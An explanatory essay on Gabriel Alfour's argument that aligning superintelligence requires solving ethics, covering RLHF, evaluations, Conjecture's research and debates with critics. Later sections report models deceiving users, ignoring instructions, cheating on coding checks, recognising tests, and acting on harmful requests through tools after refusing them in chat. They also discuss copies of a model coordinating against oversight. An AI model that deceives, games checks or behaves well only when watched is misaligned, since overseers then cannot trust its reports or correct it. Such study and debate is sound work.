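# Gabriel Alfour on why AI alignment requires solving ethics and is far from solved

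## Who Gabriel Alfour is and what he means by alignment

Gabriel Alfour is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded the London AI safety company Conjecture in 2022. He argues that people cannot align a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in every important kind of thinking, until they understand their own values and know how to make decisions together. He thinks they are a long way from both. Much of the disagreement over this position is about what "alignment" means. AI researchers use the word in several senses, and Alfour's is one of the most demanding.

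### Career

Alfour's background is in theoretical computer science. According to ControlAI's *Gabriel Alfour*, he developed a new programming language and founded a software consultancy straight out of university. The language was LIGO, which programmers use to write smart contracts, or programs that run on a blockchain. He released it in beta with *Public Launch of LIGO* (2019). In November 2020 he founded Marigold, a company that developed and tested upgrades to the Tezos blockchain.

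He had long expected AI to speed up technological progress. He became more pessimistic about it after trying GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, according to the introduction to *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), Clearer Thinking's podcast interview with him. He studied the field and joined EleutherAI, an online community that built open-source language models. There he met Connor Leahy, who had co-founded it with Sid Black. The three founded Conjecture in March 2022, according to the company's *Our Story*. The Human Podcast's *Conjecture Co-Founder & ControlAI Advisor, Gabe Alfour* lists him as Conjecture's chief technology officer. He also helped Andrea Miotti found ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for an international ban on developing superintelligence, and he advises it. He writes a blog, Cognition Café.

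Alfour told Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, that he worried about technology before he worried about AI. He likes to draw a graph of the blast radius of the largest bomb that people can build for under a million dollars. At some point the radius covers the Earth, and he doubts that today's institutions could stop someone from setting off such a bomb. He said that news of a nuclear device costing less than a thousand dollars would terrify people in the actual world, but would please everyone in a well-governed one, because they would trust each other to use it for engineering. On this view, AI gives institutions less time to catch up, and AI that acts on its own adds a further danger.

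### The Compendium

In late October 2024, Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi published *The Compendium*, a book-length online document about the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They said in their launch post that most of its points had appeared elsewhere, but they wanted to set out the whole worldview in one place for readers with no technical knowledge. They called it a "living document" and asked critics to say where the argument lost them.

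The chapters cover, in order, the state of AI today, the nature of intelligence, catastrophe, safety research, governance, the race between companies, and what readers can do. The authors argue that companies are making AI more capable mainly by spending more on it, so a shortage of scientific ideas will not slow them down. No one has a formal theory of intelligence that would show where this stops. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), the authors mean an AI that can do every task a person can do on a computer. Such an AI can also do AI research, so they expect that it will soon improve itself into a superintelligence. A superintelligence would threaten humanity even without malice, because people could not control it while it reshaped the world for its own ends.

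Leahy and colleagues estimate that living safely alongside such a system would take breakthroughs worthy of Nobel prizes, billions or trillions of dollars, and "progress in fields that resist scientific understanding". They think technical safety research is not on track to deliver this and that humanity probably lacks the time. Their main conclusion is therefore that people must act politically, by opposing the race to AGI and building global institutions mature enough to govern the technology.

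Several early readers, some of them sympathetic, found the chapter on catastrophe thin. It relies heavily on a comparison with the species that humans have driven to extinction, which suggests a danger but doesn't show how likely it is. The authors accepted that the chapter needed more detail. Because five people wrote *The Compendium*, it is best read as evidence of the views they share. Alfour's interviews and blog are a better guide to his own views on ethics.

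### How developers train and test language models

Alfour's argument is partly a criticism of current methods, which start with a language model that predicts text. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing until it can continue almost any passage, but at that stage it has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully. They most often add that tendency through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

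1. People compare answers. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and human reviewers rank them.
2. A reward model learns the ratings. This is a second model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard version, the probability that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices that the reviewers actually made.
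3. The language model trains towards high reward. It answers a large number of new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the scores are unreliable for answers very unlike the ones that people rated.

No one has to read the answers in the last step, which makes the method affordable. The model is therefore trained on a prediction of what reviewers would like, and their judgement affects it only through the sample they ranked.

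Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced RLHF in 2017, and OpenAI showed its commercial value in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Forkast's *What is AI alignment?* reports that human evaluators preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Anthropic's variant, Constitutional AI, relies less on human rankings. The model criticises its own answers against a written list of principles, and an AI also supplies feedback.

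Developers find out what the training has achieved by running evaluations, which are tests that score a model's behaviour on a set of prepared cases. A simple evaluation might give a model five hundred dangerous requests and count how many it refuses. The result covers only those five hundred requests, and Alfour is pessimistic about how much it reveals about other situations.

### What "alignment" can mean

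The narrowest sense of alignment in common use is intent alignment, a term Christiano made popular. An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not that is a good thing to want. *What is AI alignment?*, an explainer from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, follows this usage. It defines alignment as getting AI systems to do what people intend, and separates this from moral philosophy (working out what people ought to intend), governance (deterring reckless or malicious use) and capability. For example, a system that tries to predict prices and gets them wrong is incompetent but not misaligned.

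*The Compendium* defines alignment more broadly, as the ability to steer AI systems towards the goals, preferences and ethical principles of a person or group. This includes ethics but leaves open whose, so a system that faithfully served one dictator's principles would seem to qualify.

When Greenberg asked Alfour in the Clearer Thinking interview what he meant by saying that today's AI systems are not aligned, he replied, "They're not acting according to human values." He added that anyone who simply followed the systems' advice would fail to realise those values.

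Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant for letters that will persuade elderly tenants to leave before they hear about a new rent cap. The assistant understands the request, writes excellent letters, breaks no law and hides nothing from the landlord. It is intent-aligned. It also meets the definition in *The Compendium* if the landlord is the one who counts, though perhaps not if the town is. But it is misaligned in Alfour's sense, assuming human values condemn tricking old people out of their homes.

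The example involves a bad request, but Alfour's sense of alignment also differs from intent alignment when everyone means well. Greenberg suggested that when an AI disappoints people, they tend to blame a lack of intelligence. Alfour answered that a child is not aligned even with itself, because it is not yet clever enough to act in its own interest, and that calling this a mere lack of intelligence does not make the child aligned. So for Alfour, an aligned system must succeed as well as mean well, which largely removes the distinction BlueDot Impact draws between capability and alignment.

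Later in the interview he listed what success would require. Someone must find a reliable, scientific way to learn what a person's values are, then do the same for whole populations, ideally the world's, and reconcile values that contradict each other. They must then make plans that serve the reconciled values. This requires much better prediction and a better decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, so that the plans still work when their makers get things wrong. "All of this is what I call alignment," he said. A good part of the list is ethics and politics.

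He also applies the word "alignment" to human systems. Asked about Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts, he predicted that it would fail because it is "not part of an aligned system". He thinks a company, a market or a constitution can be aligned or misaligned too, and he considers most existing ones poor.

A concept this broad is hard to test. One early reader of *The Compendium* complained that its notion of alignment was too vague and unverifiable to be useful, and the complaint applies more strongly to Alfour's version. A developer can check whether a model followed an instruction, but nobody can check whether it acted according to human values without first settling what those values are. Alfour would agree and say that this is the problem he is pointing to.

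His evidence that current systems fall short is weaker than his definition of alignment. He told Greenberg that people keep AI away from foreign policy and the big decisions of their lives because they sense that it is not aligned. That may be one reason, but voters might well refuse to hand foreign policy even to a machine they thought perfectly benevolent, because they want to be able to vote the decision-maker out.

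The definition doesn't settle anything by itself either. A researcher who works on intent alignment can accept everything Alfour says about human values and reply that working them out is someone else's job. When Greenberg said that models had become much better at doing what users ask, and that some people would call this a form of alignment, Alfour agreed, "but trivially so, not in a deep way". For that to be more than a point about terminology, he has to show either that a superintelligence that only served its operator would still lead to disaster, or that nobody can build one that reliably serves its operator without solving much of the larger problem.

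### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture did not begin by trying to solve the larger problem directly. In *The Compendium - Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour* (2025), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, the two founders discussed three levels of AI safety: alignment, corrigibility and boundedness. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off, even if its values are wrong. A bounded system has limits that people know in advance, so they can rely on it being unable to do certain things. Either property would be worth having in an unaligned system.

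Conjecture announced Cognitive Emulation, or CoEm, in February 2023 as its main safety proposal. The company wanted to build AI that reasons in steps people can follow and whose abilities stop where its designers expect. Conjecture's *Ensuring a good future with advanced AI systems* sums up the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". The company considered this goal far simpler than full alignment and a useful step towards it.

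Conjecture still presents CoEm as its research agenda. The newest article it lists is a December 2024 roadmap for what it now calls "Cognitive Software", but a roadmap does not show that the limits hold in a powerful system. When Greenberg asked in July 2025 how a responsible AI company might give its systems good values, Alfour did not offer CoEm. He said that the technology does not exist yet, and that by technology he meant social technology, such as the rules and habits that let thousands of strangers write Wikipedia together.

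## Why aligning a superintelligence would mean settling ethical and political questions

Alfour's case for tying alignment to ethics and politics rests on four premises:

1. To act on someone's values, a system needs an account of those values and a way to make decisions when it does not know what will happen.
2. People lack such an account even of their own values.
3. The gap grows from one person to a society to humanity, because people's values conflict and someone has to combine them.
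4. A superintelligence would act on the largest scale, where nobody could contain its mistakes.

If all four premises hold, anyone who builds a superintelligence before people understand their values is risking everyone's future on a guess about those values. The premise about scale matters most, because without it people could notice and correct the system's mistakes, as they do with bad laws.

### What a system needs to know

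Suppose a woman asks an AI adviser whether to leave a secure job and open a restaurant. The adviser needs to know how much she values security and independence. It also needs a sensible way to choose when nobody can tell whether the restaurant will succeed. Alfour told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that today's language models lack principles for choosing under such uncertainty.

An AI might be able to learn people's values by watching them, without anyone having to write those values down, but behaviour reflects mistakes as well as values. Future of Life Institute's *Friendly AI* (2017) describes a robot that works out what a retired man values by watching him. If the man skips his exercises every morning, he may prefer to rest, or he may want to exercise but lack the willpower. The robot sees the same behaviour either way. To help him, it has to make ethical judgements about which of his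 choices express what he really wants and when to press him.

Even so, the premise is too strong if an "account" of values means a theory. A good nurse can serve her patients' values for decades without a theory of them, because most cases resemble ones she has seen before and her patients can object. Alfour accepts something like this in *Dialogue*, a 2026 written exchange with the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple. He said that people reason best about morality in narrow areas close to ordinary experience, and that outside those areas their morals "fail massively". A superintelligence would often have to act outside those areas.

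### Moral children

A child who is not aligned with itself might eat only sweets and refuse to see the dentist. Alfour thinks adults are much the same, since most have acted against their own interests and realised it only later. He told Greenberg that societies, too, are "still just moral children".

An adult can see what a child has missed, but nobody can do the same for humanity, so Alfour doubts that people could even list what they are missing. He asked Greenberg whether he would let a language model guide his entire life based on ten pages he had written about his values after long introspection. Greenberg, who has helped build a test of people's intrinsic values, agreed that its results were not accurate enough for that, though he thought the test was a step in the right direction.

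This refusal is fairly weak evidence, because people might distrust the model, or want to keep making their own choices even if the ten pages were perfect. The comparison with children also assumes that there is such a thing as moral adulthood, and nobody has seen a civilisation that has reached it.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer offers an analogy that does not need this assumption, in which ants try to align humans with ants. The ants would have to express their aims in ant concepts, which cover very little of what humans can do. Their instructions could go badly wrong even if the ants were as wise as ants can be.

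### Whose values

*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* points out that a household robot cannot always please everyone if it serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Alfour expects the problem to be much worse with whole populations. Some values contradict each other, and others cannot be satisfied because they depend on beings that do not exist.

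Alfour gave Greenberg the example of a model that has to choose between ten atheists and ten Christians. An atheist developer would want it to side with the atheists, believing atheism to be true, while a Christian developer would want it to side with the Christians, believing the atheists have left out God. Each would call the model aligned if it agreed with them. Alfour considers this an easy case, because everyone can see the conflict. He said that if he and Greenberg listed a thousand such contradictions, they should conclude that they had missed a million more.

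*The Compendium*, which Alfour co-wrote, reaches the same conclusion. It argues that the difficulty of finding out what people want "explodes" when moving from one person to all of humanity. Cultures, religions and countries disagree about immigration, the role of the state and what is moral, and science has made little progress in resolving these disagreements into a fixed set of values. If nobody resolves them, Alfour and his co-authors expect people to lose the future to AI systems that defend "a shadow of what we actually care about".

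They add that people need better science in every technical field to predict the consequences of their actions, and that people also need to understand whole organisations as well as single machines. A complete understanding of one language model would not explain most frontier AI research, just as solving neuroscience would not explain how a company works.

Nearly all researchers would agree that values conflict. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, lists as open questions whether to align AI with preferences or with a moral theory, what to do when preferences differ, and how to allow for moral uncertainty. But people with conflicting values may not have to combine them. Christians and atheists share cities without merging their beliefs, because the law lets them live as they choose. They need a joint answer only when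 one decision binds everybody, such as whether to go to war. Decisions about a superintelligence could well bind everybody too.

### Mistakes that nobody can contain

Greenberg suggested that developers could write enough test cases to find and fix a finite number of problems. Alfour replied by asking whether someone who knew the principles of good conduct, and wrote them into a constitution, would trust a world government that simply followed it, with no second attempt. He thinks they obviously would not, because people are too bad at predicting how large systems behave.

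Greenberg pointed out that AI companies do revise their systems constantly. Alfour agreed that this could work. He would accept an international agreement to develop AI in small steps, under which systems could act on their own for longer periods only after proving safe over shorter ones. But he objects that the companies want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and to automate AI research, which would end this trial and correction. *The Compendium*, which he co-wrote, suggests that an AI about as smart as humanity could pass every human scientific frontier within weeks or months.

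So the conclusion depends on speed. If AI improved slowly and people kept the power to correct it, they could work out much of what they value along the way. Dalrymple argued in *Dialogue* that AI self-improvement had turned out to be gradual. He also said that Anthropic's model Claude Opus runs as millions of copies, none with much advantage over the others, and he saw no reason for one system to come to dominate. Alfour replied that he would expect a society of a million copies to keep lying to him. His reply does not show that one system will dominate, but it does suggest that a million systems with the same flaw may be little safer than one.

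Alfour told Greenberg that the first superintelligence's early values would be too incoherent for it to lock in its makers' values for ever, as some people fear. He expects more consistent values to emerge only after a good deal of self-improvement, and nobody would have chosen them.

### What an understanding of goodness should answer

Alfour told Dalrymple that anyone who had discovered what goodness is should be able to answer questions such as these:

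- Which constitutions would be strictly better?
- How can a person or a group make clearly better decisions?
- What should a being do if it has unilateral power over all others?

He added several current disputes, over abortion, embryo selection and extreme concentrations of power. Dalrymple addressed some of these but called the question about constitutions too vague, since people have to endorse a constitution. He gave the same answer to the other two general questions. His reply is reasonable for constitutions, because one that works in a small, trusting country might fail in a divided one, so there may be no single ranking of them.

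The question about unilateral power is harder to set aside, because a superintelligence might actually face it. Even if it should hand the power back, someone would still have to decide who receives it and what should happen if the recipients use it against each other.

### Old constitutions and cheap bombs

The political half of the argument is about how people make decisions together. Alfour complained to Greenberg that countries still use constitutions about 250 years old, which assume that people travel by horse. Laws also improve slowly. Lawyers and lobbyists look for ways around a new law as soon as it passes, while legislators may take years, or several elections, to respond.

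His remedies are mostly ways to learn faster. He would test a change in the minimum wage in one city or state before the whole country adopted it, and would let one city try communism and another anarcho-capitalism, a system of markets without a state. Leaders would regularly poll all citizens, or all the PhDs in a field. Every law, institution and even company would expire on a set date unless someone renewed it.

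The complaint about age fits the United States best, since Germany's constitution dates from 1949 and France's from 1958. Local experiments also have limits, because a city can test a minimum wage but not a nuclear deterrent. Greenberg thought Americans would do better to follow their Constitution more carefully, and doubted that they could now write a better one. Alfour answered that he wants to build on old institutions, not throw them away, and that ambition is missing. In the late eighteenth century people wrote a lot of political philosophy and acted on it, whereas the modern progress movement is mostly interested in technology and economic growth.

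People would welcome a superintelligence that did exactly what its owner asked only in a world where they also welcomed Alfour's thousand-dollar nuclear device. Michael Nielsen (2025) makes a similar point in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escapes control.

But people can manage dangerous technology without first agreeing about ethics. Governments with very different values already cooperate to restrict the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks that safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. His view supports Alfour's concern with institutions and does not require anyone to settle what goodness is.

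### The wrong of a large power gap

Alfour also has a moral objection that would apply even if alignment succeeded. He told Dalrymple that when one party is far more powerful than another, it can compel the weaker one to do things, and he believes this is wrong. He thinks it is wrong even when it is unavoidable, as with parents and children. Building entities much more powerful than humans would create such a relationship on purpose. In his view, creating them would be bad even if they wanted what is good for people and achieved it.

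Political philosophers in the republican tradition make a similar point about a slave with a kind master. The slave may live comfortably, but only as long as the master chooses. Most people nevertheless accept that a state may compel its citizens, partly because citizens can vote a government out and take it to court. This suggests that power is wrong when nobody can check it, and that a superintelligence would be less objectionable if people could reliably overrule it.

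The principle also creates a problem for Alfour's own politics, because a body strong enough to stop every company and country from building superintelligence would have great power to compel others. He would probably answer that such a body should be based on consent. He told Greenberg that a well-designed constitution should spread because other governments choose to adopt it, and that he would trust nobody with world government today.

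In *Dialogue*, Dalrymple replied that it is too late to avoid the risk. He thinks existing systems are powerful enough to do serious harm through cyberattacks, biology and damage to public knowledge, so freezing AI at its present level would probably go badly. He would rather let it grow more capable, because he thinks a good superintelligence is now likely enough to justify the risk. If he is right, creating the power gap may be the least bad choice, but people would still live under a power they had not agreed to.

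### Compliance instead of goodness

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes a more modest goal for alignment. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he writes that it is "not about loving humanity; it’s about robust reasonable compliance". In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he argues that alignment needs many rounds of experiments and much more computing power, not just one clever idea. He wants researchers to use that computing power to make models follow intentions and tell the truth, to monitor them, and to align groups of them.

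Alfour's programme needs this work as well. *Why ASI Alignment Is Hard* lists several conflicts in what people want, but says these "aren’t even the real problems". Developers also cannot build exactly what they specify, or know exactly what they have built, so even a perfect theory of ethics would be little use if they could not get a machine to follow it.

An assistant that complies with instructions does not have to solve ethics, but much then depends on what "reasonable" means. The assistant that wrote letters to trick elderly tenants out of their homes complied with its instructions. If a reasonable assistant would have refused, its designers must decide what counts as reasonable. They could borrow ordinary standards of decency, as courts do, without a complete moral theory. Moore and Gottlieb ask in their lecture slides, *Alignment*, whether people who set out to align AI will end up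 making a moral agent, and a system that knew when to refuse would be some way towards being one.

The larger ethical questions pass to whoever gives the AI its orders. dw2 (2025) warns in *The Oligarch Control Problem* that the few people who control near-AGI systems could themselves be a catastrophic danger. Having people answer these questions is still an improvement if voters and courts can restrain those people, but not if the AI makes its owner too powerful to restrain.

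The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, also sets a narrower target, which is to avoid losing control of AI while still getting its main benefits. He describes a spectrum of ways to lose control, from an AI with almost no power escaping a secure laboratory to an AI that people have already put in charge of their companies, courts and armies. Compliance suits the first case better, because an AI that runs a whole society will make countless choices that nobody told it to make.

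Carlsmith does not think alignment requires a very sophisticated philosophical achievement. He thinks there are only facts about what you would value after various kinds of reflection, and you have to choose which of them to trust. A reader commenting on *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* replied that this view is itself a theory of what moral claims are (a metaethical theory), and would be a sophisticated achievement if correct. The reader did not want humanity to bet everything on any such theory yet.

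### Negotiated norms

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, separates the technical problem of building values into AI from the question of which values to choose. Because reasonable people disagree about morality, he and others look for principles that the people affected could accept as fair despite their differences, rather than asking developers to find the one true moral theory.

In one trial, organisers asked 500 people, chosen to represent the US population, how a chatbot should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. Republicans and Democrats agreed on the values it should use but still disagreed about abortion itself. This is encouraging, but agreeing on how an adviser should treat people is easier than agreeing on a law that binds both sides.

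An early reader of *The Compendium* proposed that AI should follow a constitution with its own procedures for resolving conflicts and making amendments, so that nobody would have to settle every disagreement in advance. This would remove the need for a finished moral theory, but people would still have to decide who takes part, when a majority may overrule a minority, and who speaks for future generations. Alfour could accept the proposal and say that nobody yet knows how to run such a process for the whole world. The amendment procedure would also work only if the superintelligence let people use it.

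*Why Solving Alignment Is Likely a Category Mistake* raises the more radical objection that expecting a solution to alignment is like expecting a paper titled "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". If that is right, final answers about ethics will never come. Alfour's position is more plausible as a demand for much better ways of making and correcting decisions.

### Loyal armies

The reader who called *The Compendium*'s concept of alignment too vague to verify also argued that people control dangerous powers without solving ethics. Armies have weapons that no civilian agency could match, yet most countries do not suffer constant coups. Governments manage this even though they cannot control how their generals grew up or read and edit their minds, and AI developers have far more influence over their models. Loyalty is also easier to check than goodness, because outsiders can see whether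 generals obey an elected government.

Another reader replied that a general who orders troops to storm the capital needs thousands of people to cooperate, and that in a stable country they would report him instead. On this account, armies stay loyal largely because soldiers expect one another to refuse, whatever the generals' values are. AI systems might lack this safeguard, since copies of one model have almost the same training and could act together much more easily. Others in the discussion argued that a billion copies would also struggle to organise a revolt and hide it.

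Rules can help too. *On the Impossibility of AI Alignment* (2023) points out that governments and corporations are cleverer and stronger than any individual and do not share everyone's goals, yet rules against slavery, jailing opponents and forbidding emigration often restrain them. The rules are imprecise, so a would-be dictator can lock up journalists for "endangering national security". They also work only while someone is strong enough to enforce them, and it is doubtful that anyone could enforce them on a superintelligence.

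These rules also have moral content, since people had to decide slavery was wrong before banning it. A good army depends on moral judgment too. Soldiers have sometimes saved lives by refusing to fire on a crowd, and designers who want an AI to do the same must decide which orders it should refuse.

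## Why he thinks current training and testing fall short

Even if designers knew exactly which orders an AI should refuse, they would still have to check that it refuses them. Developers check with evaluations, and when a model fails one, they usually train it until it passes. Alfour thinks this training removes only the faults people can see and makes the evaluation useless as a later check.

### Running out of tests

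On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg mentioned that models make up facts and tell people what they seem to want to hear, so two users who word a question differently can get opposite answers. Alfour replied that these faults are "easy mode", because everyone can see what is wrong.

Alfour described a cycle in which someone notices a fault and writes an evaluation for it, and developers adjust the model until it scores well. He called this "hill climbing on what's easily visible". People's understanding of alignment limits the tests they can write. Once large language models (LLMs) pass them all, he said, nobody has "any ability left to discern whether LLMs are aligned or not". A model with good values would get the same scores as one that has only learned the tests.

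Alfour regards adults as moral children, so he thinks they don't know what their tests for a superintelligence leave out. A six-year-old writing such tests might check that the AI shares its toys, never shouts and gives everyone a turn. Developers could train a model to a perfect score, but no adult would then let it run a hospital, because her tests would miss too much.

Short tests have a similar weakness. If developers watched an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) manage a customer's money sensibly for an hour, they would not learn whether ten years of its help would leave the customer unable to manage money without it. Alfour said that people have no theory for extrapolating from an hour to years, or from a shopping list to humanity.

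Suppose a model correctly handles all five hundred dangerous requests in a test, and these are a random sample of the dangerous requests it will receive. Its true failure rate is probably below 0.6%, because a model that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. But this calculation doesn't hold if developers trained the model on those same requests, or if users later send kinds of request that nobody sampled, and Alfour's cycle involves both problems.

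Developers can partly address this by keeping some tests out of training, paying people to attack the model in new ways, and studying what goes wrong when millions of people use it. Their supply of tests grows with experience. This helps with any fault that someone eventually recognises, but not with harm that people mistake for good service. Alfour admits that he can't give examples of faults nobody knows about, which makes his claim hard to establish or refute.

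Tests also don't need to cover everything if training generalises. In *Dialogue*, Dalrymple pointed to research on emergent misalignment, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Dalrymple took this as evidence that good behaviour can spread from narrow training too. Alfour said he cared very little about the result, but acknowledged he might have missed something. He should probably care more, because a limited set of tests could achieve a lot if good behaviour spreads that easily. But a model might instead learn to behave well only when someone seems to be checking.

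### Good intentions that do harm

Alfour compares this with what he thinks happened to people. Societies once had many people who openly wished others harm, and they punished bad intentions severely. Some people responded by lying about their intentions. Others, he says, rearranged their whole inner lives so that nobody could convict them of meaning harm. They mean well, but have traumas, compulsions and limitations that stop them from doing what is good for others, or even for themselves.

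Alfour doubts that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would be enough even if it exposed every lie, because he expects training to produce AI systems with faults that involve neither lying nor malice. A manager, for example, might sincerely care about her staff and still be unable to tell any of them that their work is poor. He considers faults of this kind harder to diagnose than malice and more dangerous in a very powerful system.

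The history is speculative, and Alfour offered no evidence that punishment caused these compulsions. People also had such problems before anyone tried to punish bad intentions. The analogy still helps separate two things that developers might miss. One is a model with hidden aims, which better tools could expose. The other is a model that does harm without having bad aims, and people need to know what is good for them to recognise that harm. Only the second case supports Alfour's claim that alignment requires ethics.

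### *The Compendium* on technical methods

*The Compendium* similarly criticizes RLHF and other forms of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It calls them "whack-a-mole" fixes, which train a system not to show a problem but leave the cause in place. It says the same of scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI on work that people struggle to check. It also warns that companies can use interpretability findings to build more capable systems faster.

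One early reader asked what evidence supported these claims, since training a model to avoid bad behaviour does seem to carry over to new cases. Another thought scalable oversight was far too varied to dismiss as whack-a-mole, and could not see how interpretability would speed up the race.

A third reader replied with three papers from October 2024, one of which he had co-written. In them, safety training for chat did not transfer well to agents built from the same models. A model would refuse to explain how to do something harmful, then do it when it had the tools. Someone answered that Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused in 85% of cases, and suggested that the models had failed to understand the consequences of their actions. The co-author agreed that some smarter models did better but still found the gap worrying. The papers support the complaint that good behaviour in one setting may not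 carry over to another, but they don't show that anyone was confused about ethics, because the researchers already knew which actions were harmful.

Some researchers hope to have AI do the alignment research. *The Compendium* argues that people would still have to check the results, which it compares to "a group of preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins". It says that checking a single breakthrough could take years. One reader thought a more gradual change was more likely, in which the task would be more like smart scientists reviewing slightly smarter ones who have to show all their reasoning. That would be much easier, as long as AI improves slowly and its written reasoning reflects what it is doing.

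Barak is more hopeful about technical work than Alfour, but in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* he also argues that current alignment is not good enough to hand the research over to AI. He says researchers have not fully solved dishonesty or reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task.

### Principles that contradict each other

When Greenberg asked about Constitutional AI, Alfour said the written principles would contradict each other and nobody could say what the correct outcome should be when they did. He wouldn't even predict that a model would fail to meet the specification, because he thinks no specification exists.

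He used "do no harm" as an example. Someone who buys the last item in a shop may deprive a person who needed it more, and someone who goes for a walk may step on ants. A country that resists an invasion harms the invaders. A useful principle would have to include a way to measure harms and decide when to accept them. Greenberg added that a person who tried to live by such a list for a week would almost immediately find it impossible.

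In *Dialogue*, Dalrymple told Alfour that models probably need less reinforcement learning and a better constitution than Claude's new one, which he called good but not perfect. Alfour answered that the constitution was not the bottleneck. He said people do not yet have all the pieces of morality and are very far from being able to write them down.

This objection does bear on ethics, because better engineering can't determine which of two conflicting principles a model should follow. But principles can be useful without settling every conflict. Doctors have worked with "do no harm" for centuries, even though surgery injures patients, and they learn from training and example which harms are acceptable. A model might learn in the same way. Alfour's objection is more serious for decisions that no doctor, judge or government has had to make.

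### Deception in chats and code

Alfour's evidence about current models comes mostly from using them. He told Dalrymple that they regularly lie to him or try to deceive him for no good reason, even though developers have used RLHF to make them honest. He called Claude Opus "very deceptive", both in chats and in Cursor, an AI coding tool. He also said Cursor users often see a model do something they told it not to do.

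Dalrymple agreed that models often try to deceive their users, and that this is bad. He gave two causes:

- **Reinforcement learning on coding tasks.** A model earns a reward when its program passes automatic checks, and it can sometimes pass them by cheating. Dalrymple thinks this rewards "a cheating personality" and teaches the model to associate coding with amorality.
- **Hostile instructions.** Companies that build products on a model often put strict orders in front of every conversation, for example that using a certain tool to edit a file is a critical error. He thinks these orders make it harder for the model to behave well.

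The first cause is plausible, but it would explain bad behaviour in coding better than in chats, where Alfour says he also sees it. Neither of them counted cases, so we can't tell from their exchange how much deception each cause explains. Ignoring an instruction about a tool may just be carelessness. Everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't lie about whether a program works, so we can learn little from these failures about whether people understand ethics. The failures fit Alfour's account of training, since developers rewarded a measurable result and also got cheating.

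In the comments below the exchange, Dalrymple recommended insisting on honesty and learning to detect increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour called this advice harmful. He said that if a user objects to a few lies and no subtler ones follow, this is evidence that the model has understood what lying is and given it up. But if the lies get subtler until the user stops finding them, the user has probably just reached the limit of what he can detect.

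Dalrymple answered that he still finds subtle deceptions every day. He blames training in which a less intelligent party controls the rewards of a more intelligent one, and he expects a more truthful tendency to prevail once AI can improve itself freely. If he is right about the cause, the problem should get worse as long as people control training, because the gap in intelligence will grow.

Alfour also said that models are "formally confused" about which actions are good, because they give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the prompt. People's moral answers also change with the wording of a question, so inconsistency alone doesn't show that a model has less moral knowledge than a person. But if a government acted on a model's advice, its policy might depend on how an official phrased the request, and nobody could tell which answer was right without an independent way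 to judge.

He thinks the problem will become harder to see as models improve. Models learn what people believe is good more easily than what is actually good, so they will get better at satisfying people's mistaken beliefs. RLHF encourages this because it trains a model to give answers that reviewers are likely to approve. Reviewers in a slave-owning society would have rewarded a polite defence of slavery, and a model that predicted their ratings more accurately would only have written a more persuasive defence.

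### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also lose their value because models notice them. Language models sometimes write during an evaluation that it looks like a test. If a model can recognise a test, a good score may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Alfour expected tests to stop being informative because people would run out of ideas, but this could happen sooner if models recognise the tests, even where everyone agrees on what good behaviour is.

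Failures in everyday use could reveal what the tests missed. Alfour was sceptical when Greenberg suggested that shocking failures by agents might change people's minds about AI. He expected people to stop using agents where they obviously failed, and to miss harms that build up over months. When a rare disaster happened, he thought people would blame the user, or say that the system had been aligned 99.9999% of the time. At that rate, a system handling a billion requests a day would still fail a thousand times a day.

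### Researchers who expect present methods to work

Some specialists have become much more optimistic. According to Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. The following month Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

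Dalrymple's optimism doesn't depend on evaluations. He told Alfour that question-and-answer tests don't measure goodness at all, and that Anthropic's misalignment score is an unreliable measure of it. He puts more trust in people who have spent over a thousand hours with language models, and thinks some of them can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Alfour's objection to short tests also applies to these two-hour assessments.

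Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, takes a position between the two. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls current models pretty well aligned but expects harder problems as they become more capable. He writes that if developers only had to "train away easily detectable behavioral issues", alignment would be about as hard as inventing the steam engine, and he would not expect them to fail. So he accepts that the cycle Alfour describes works on visible faults but agrees that it may not be enough. He worries about supervising systems cleverer than their supervisors, which would be a problem even if people agreed completely about ethics.

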